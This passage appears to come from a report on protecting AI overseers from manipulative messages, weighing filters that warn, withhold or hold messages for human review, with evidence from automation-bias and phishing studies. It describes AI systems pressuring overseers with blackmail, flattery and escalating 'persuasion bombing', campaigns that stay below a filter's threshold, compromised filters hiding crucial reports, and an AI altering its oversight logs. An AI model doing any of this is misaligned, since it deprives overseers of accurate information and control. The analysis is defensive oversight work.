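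In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on automation. They ranked the versions of each system by how much it did for its users, then calculated the correlation between that ranking and people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. With more automation, people did better while the system worked (0.51) but worse when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger in experiments that compared a machine that only analysed information with one that also chose what to do (0.68 and −0.90). People who no longer make choices seem to lose track of the situation. *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, also recommends giving users an active role.

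These results favour warning, although they apply only partly to filters. The −0.90 comes from six experiments at most, and most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. The experiments also tested breakdowns in which people had to do the machine's task themselves, whereas an overseer gets no signal to take over when a filter wrongly deletes a message.

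### Automation bias and false alarms

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms. An error of commission is following wrong advice, such as dismissing an honest report because the filter flagged it. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. An overseer would make an error of omission by trusting a manipulative message that the filter had missed, much as readers of labelled headlines believed the unlabelled ones more. The cadet experiment tested only errors of commission.

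Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on AI advice and found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers judging matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Among studies of experts doing tasks that matched their work, three found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none. This is encouraging for overseers who understand the subject of the messages they receive.

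Even knowledgeable people may leave a wrong verdict in place if changing it is inconvenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. An overseer would probably open fewer withheld messages if opening each one required filling in a form.

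People can also ignore correct output from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Frequent false alarms give people a reason to discount a system. Cybersecurity analysts have this problem with intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for attacks. According to *Cry Wolf* (2020), often more than 95% of these programs' alarms are false, and analysts may have to examine hundreds or thousands of them.

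Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, randomly assigned participants to sets of simulated alarms in which either 50% or 86% were false. The 86% group was 40% slower. Their precision, the share of alarms they judged real that were real, was 47% lower. They did not miss significantly more attacks.

An analyst's precision can fall even if their judgement stays the same. For example, an analyst might always recognise 80% of real alarms and mistake 20% of false ones for real. If half the alarms are false, 80% of those the analyst passes on will be real. If 86% are false, only 39% will be, a fall of about half. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false alarms waste time than that they make people careless, an effect that might take months of work to develop.

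### Phishing warnings at a large company

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. They resemble attempts to manipulate an overseer because both reach people at work and try to get them to take a particular action. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied warnings and training at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees during their normal work.

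The researchers randomly assigned employees to see no warning, a short warning that the email looked suspicious, or a detailed one that listed the reasons, such as a mismatch between the sender's name and address. They counted dangerous actions, such as entering a password on the fake website.

| Warning | Dangerous actions | Share of emails that led to one (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,994 | 7.6% |
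| Short | 998 | 2.5% |
| Detailed | 893 | 2.3% |

The email warnings prevented about two thirds of the dangerous actions, and the detailed version was not significantly better than the short one. Simulated users, however, benefited more from an AI warden when it could explain its concern. The email warnings listed technical clues, which may mean little to someone in a hurry, while the warden advised users on the decision they were making.

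Training did not help. The company showed half the employees a web page about phishing whenever they fell for one of the emails. These employees took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 taken by those who never saw the page. In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training may have created a false sense of security. Employees could close the page without reading it, so the study is weak evidence about mandatory courses. But overseers who know that a filter is checking their messages might become complacent in the same way.

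The warnings would probably work less well for overseers than these figures suggest. The company put them only on its own fake phishing emails, so employees never saw false warnings that could have taught them to ignore real ones. The emails were also typical mass phishing, such as parcel notices and password prompts, and a message written for one overseer could be more convincing. Even with these simple emails, repeated attempts led a quarter of employees to take a dangerous action at least once.

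### Ten manipulative messages in 10,000

Suppose overseers receive 10,000 messages, of which ten are manipulative. A filter catches 90% of the manipulative ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag nine manipulative messages and about 100 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why this happens to any detector of rare events. People tend to judge a detector by how many attacks it catches and forget how few attacks there are. The false alarm rate matters more. If the filter caught all ten manipulative messages, the share of correct flags would rise only to 9%. If it still caught nine but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of legitimate messages, the share would rise to 47%.

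Deleting all 109 messages would stop nine attempts at manipulation but also remove 100 legitimate messages. Labelling them would keep every message, but some of the manipulation would still work and overseers would doubt some honest messages. The better choice depends on how much harm a manipulative message does compared with the value of a legitimate one.

Suppose a legitimate message is worth one unit, and a false warning reduces that value to the overseer by a tenth because it makes them doubt the message. The table shows the net benefit of each response compared with having no filter.

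| Response to the 109 flagged messages | A manipulative message does 10 units of harm | A manipulative message does 100 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them all | −10 | +800 |
| Label them, and half the harm remains | +35 | +440 |
| Label them, and 5% of the harm remains | +76 | +845 |

In the first column, deletion prevents 90 units of harm but destroys 100 units of value. If labels halve the harm, they prevent 45 units of harm and destroy 10 units of value. When manipulation is ten times as harmful as a legitimate message is valuable, deletion is worse than doing nothing. When it is 100 times as harmful, deletion is better than a weak warning but worse than a very effective one.

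### A rule for choosing between warning and withholding

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a single message. It is an illustration of what matters, and the values below are invented. Let:

- p be the chance that the message is manipulative
- M be the harm it does if it is manipulative and the overseer gets no warning
- r be the share of that harm that remains after a warning
- L be the value of the message if it is legitimate
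- t be the share of that value lost when a warning makes the overseer doubt it

If the filter warns, the expected loss is p·r·M from manipulation that still works, plus (1 − p)·t·L from undue doubt. If it withholds the message, the expected loss is (1 − p)·L, because the overseer loses the whole value of a legitimate message. Withholding is therefore better when:

p·r·M > (1 − p)(1 − t)·L

Rearranging this gives the chance of manipulation above which withholding is better:

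threshold for p = (1 − t)·L ÷ [r·M + (1 − t)·L]

If M is ten times L and t is 0.1, the threshold for withholding is about 15% when half the harm remains after a warning (r = 0.5), and 64% when 5% remains (r = 0.05). The threshold is higher when warnings work better because withholding then prevents less additional harm. In the example of 10,000 messages, a flag has on average an 8% chance of being correct, which is below both thresholds, so the filter should warn in both cases.

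A warning is better than no warning when the harm it prevents, p(1 − r)·M, exceeds the doubt it causes, (1 − p)·t·L. With the same values and r = 0.5, this requires p to be above about 2%. The filter would then leave messages alone below 2%, warn between 2% and 15%, and withhold above 15%. A filter that gives each message its own probability could use all three responses, instead of treating all 109 flagged messages as equally suspicious.

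The experiments give rough values for r. About 0.3 of the dangerous actions remained in the phishing study, and about 0.46 of the bad choices remained with the AI warden, assuming that nobody would have chosen badly without the chatbot. If M is ten times L, r = 0.3 gives a threshold of 23%. t is harder to estimate because the warden's average effect on good choices covers all conversations with honest assistants, and the loss was probably larger in those where it gave a false warning. M and L are the least certain, because no experiment has measured how much harm misleading an overseer does.

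False alarms can also change r and t over time. Overseers who learn to ignore warnings will have less undue doubt, but the warnings will also prevent less harm. If r rises to 0.9 and t falls to 0.02, the threshold drops from 15% to about 10%. Too many false alarms would thus seem to justify more withholding. Reducing them would be better, since it would make both warnings and withholding more accurate.

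### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats p as known, but in practice it is the filter's own estimate. An overconfident filter will withhold too much, even if it applies the rule perfectly. A filter compromised by a manipulator could assign a high p to the reports that the overseer most needs.

Even a small chance that the filter has been compromised can outweigh a large everyday benefit from deletion. In the second column of the table, deletion is 360 units better than a warning that leaves half the harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has compromised the filter and will use it to hide one crucial report, which the overseer would have read and believed despite a warning. Deletion is then worse on average if hiding that report does more than 36,000 units of harm, or 360 times as much as an ordinary manipulative message. If the overseer approved a dangerous AI system because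 the report was hidden, the harm could easily be that large.

The rule also gives all legitimate messages the same value, but the ones a filter wrongly flags may be unusually important. An engineer who has just found a serious fault may write with fear and urgency, which a filter could misclassify as pressure. If the value of such a message equals the harm of a manipulative one (L = M), the threshold rises from 15% to 64%.

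When a filter deletes messages without telling anyone, its mistakes are hard to discover. An overseer who reads 109 labelled messages can learn that about 100 were harmless and ask for a better filter. If the filter had secretly deleted them instead, its owner could assume that all 109 were manipulative.

Some content also persuades or pressures people despite a warning. Knowing that a message is blackmail does not remove the threat, and a warning about a flattering message may not stop the flattery from working. If a warning has no effect (r = 1), the threshold in the first example is about 8%, almost exactly the share of correct flags. Someone other than the intended recipient could handle such messages, so that the organisation still learns of the threat.

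Overseers who respond to a warning by questioning the sender could expose themselves to more persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 consultants used GPT-4, a model long since replaced, to recommend an investment. When the consultants challenged its answers, the model often defended them with more statistics, then with apologies and flattery, and then with a wider range of arguments. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation and using separate AI systems to criticise the answers. An overseer who doubts an AI's report should likewise check the test log before questioning the AI.

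Finally, the rule applies to each message separately. A slow campaign could shift an overseer's judgement a little with each message while keeping every message below the warning threshold.

### Holds that people can reverse

A filter can hold a message behind a notice instead of deleting it. In terms of the stages of automation, the filter still chooses and acts, but a person can veto its choice. If the message is legitimate, that person may lose only the time it takes to open it. Holding a message could make it more tempting, although the experiments on "forbidden" headlines found only mixed evidence of reactance.

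The overseer's veto is less useful when the message is designed to persuade the overseer. A second person who has no stake in the decision and is not under the same deadline can review the message instead. A manipulator who has studied the overseer may know nothing about this reviewer.

Suppose a reviewer checks all 109 flagged messages in the example. The reviewer releases 95% of the legitimate ones but lets through 10% of the manipulative ones, which do their full harm. Each released legitimate message loses a tenth of its value because of the delay. Keeping a message on hold has the same effect as deleting it.

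| | 10 units of harm per manipulative message | 100 units of harm per manipulative message |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 81 | 810 |
| Value of legitimate messages lost | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Net benefit of holding and reviewing | +67 | +796 |
| Net benefit of deleting | −10 | +800 |

Review is almost as good as deletion when deletion works well, and avoids most of the damage when deletion works badly. It would also limit the harm from a compromised filter, because the reviewer could release the crucial report. It is slightly worse than a warning that removes 95% of the harm, but no experiment with people has found a warning that effective.

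These figures leave out the reviewer's time. In the first column, review is about 32 units better than a warning that leaves half the harm. That advantage disappears if reviewing each of the 109 messages takes time worth more than about 0.3 units. A filter should therefore send for review only the messages it would otherwise withhold, and label the rest.

The phishing study suggests that such a workload can be manageable. Employees reported 7,191 suspicious emails in addition to the simulated ones. An automated checker assessed them all, and IT staff made the final decision on 689, or about 1.5 a day. They overturned the checker's verdict on 50 of those, about one in 14. Nobody knows how many errors the checker made on the emails that staff did not examine. It is also easier to verify a web address than a technical argument about an AI system's safety.

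Review also takes time, which matters if a held message reports a real emergency. The organisation has to decide what happens to a message that nobody reviews by the deadline. Keeping it hidden effectively deletes it. If it instead goes to the overseer with a warning, a manipulator could try to flood the reviewer with suspicious messages so that the important one gets through. Releasing it with a warning is probably still safer for most messages, except for threats and other content that a warning does little to weaken.

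Auditors could check a record of holds as they would a record of deletions. In *Secure human oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) warn that oversight is itself a target for attackers, and that an AI system with access to the logs could alter them. The filter should therefore not be able to edit its own record.

Overseers also have to be willing to use their veto. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making sure they know they may override a system, ensuring that doing so does not harm their careers, and including cases in their training where the system is known to be wrong. With a filter, an employer could occasionally hold a harmless message and see whether anyone releases it.
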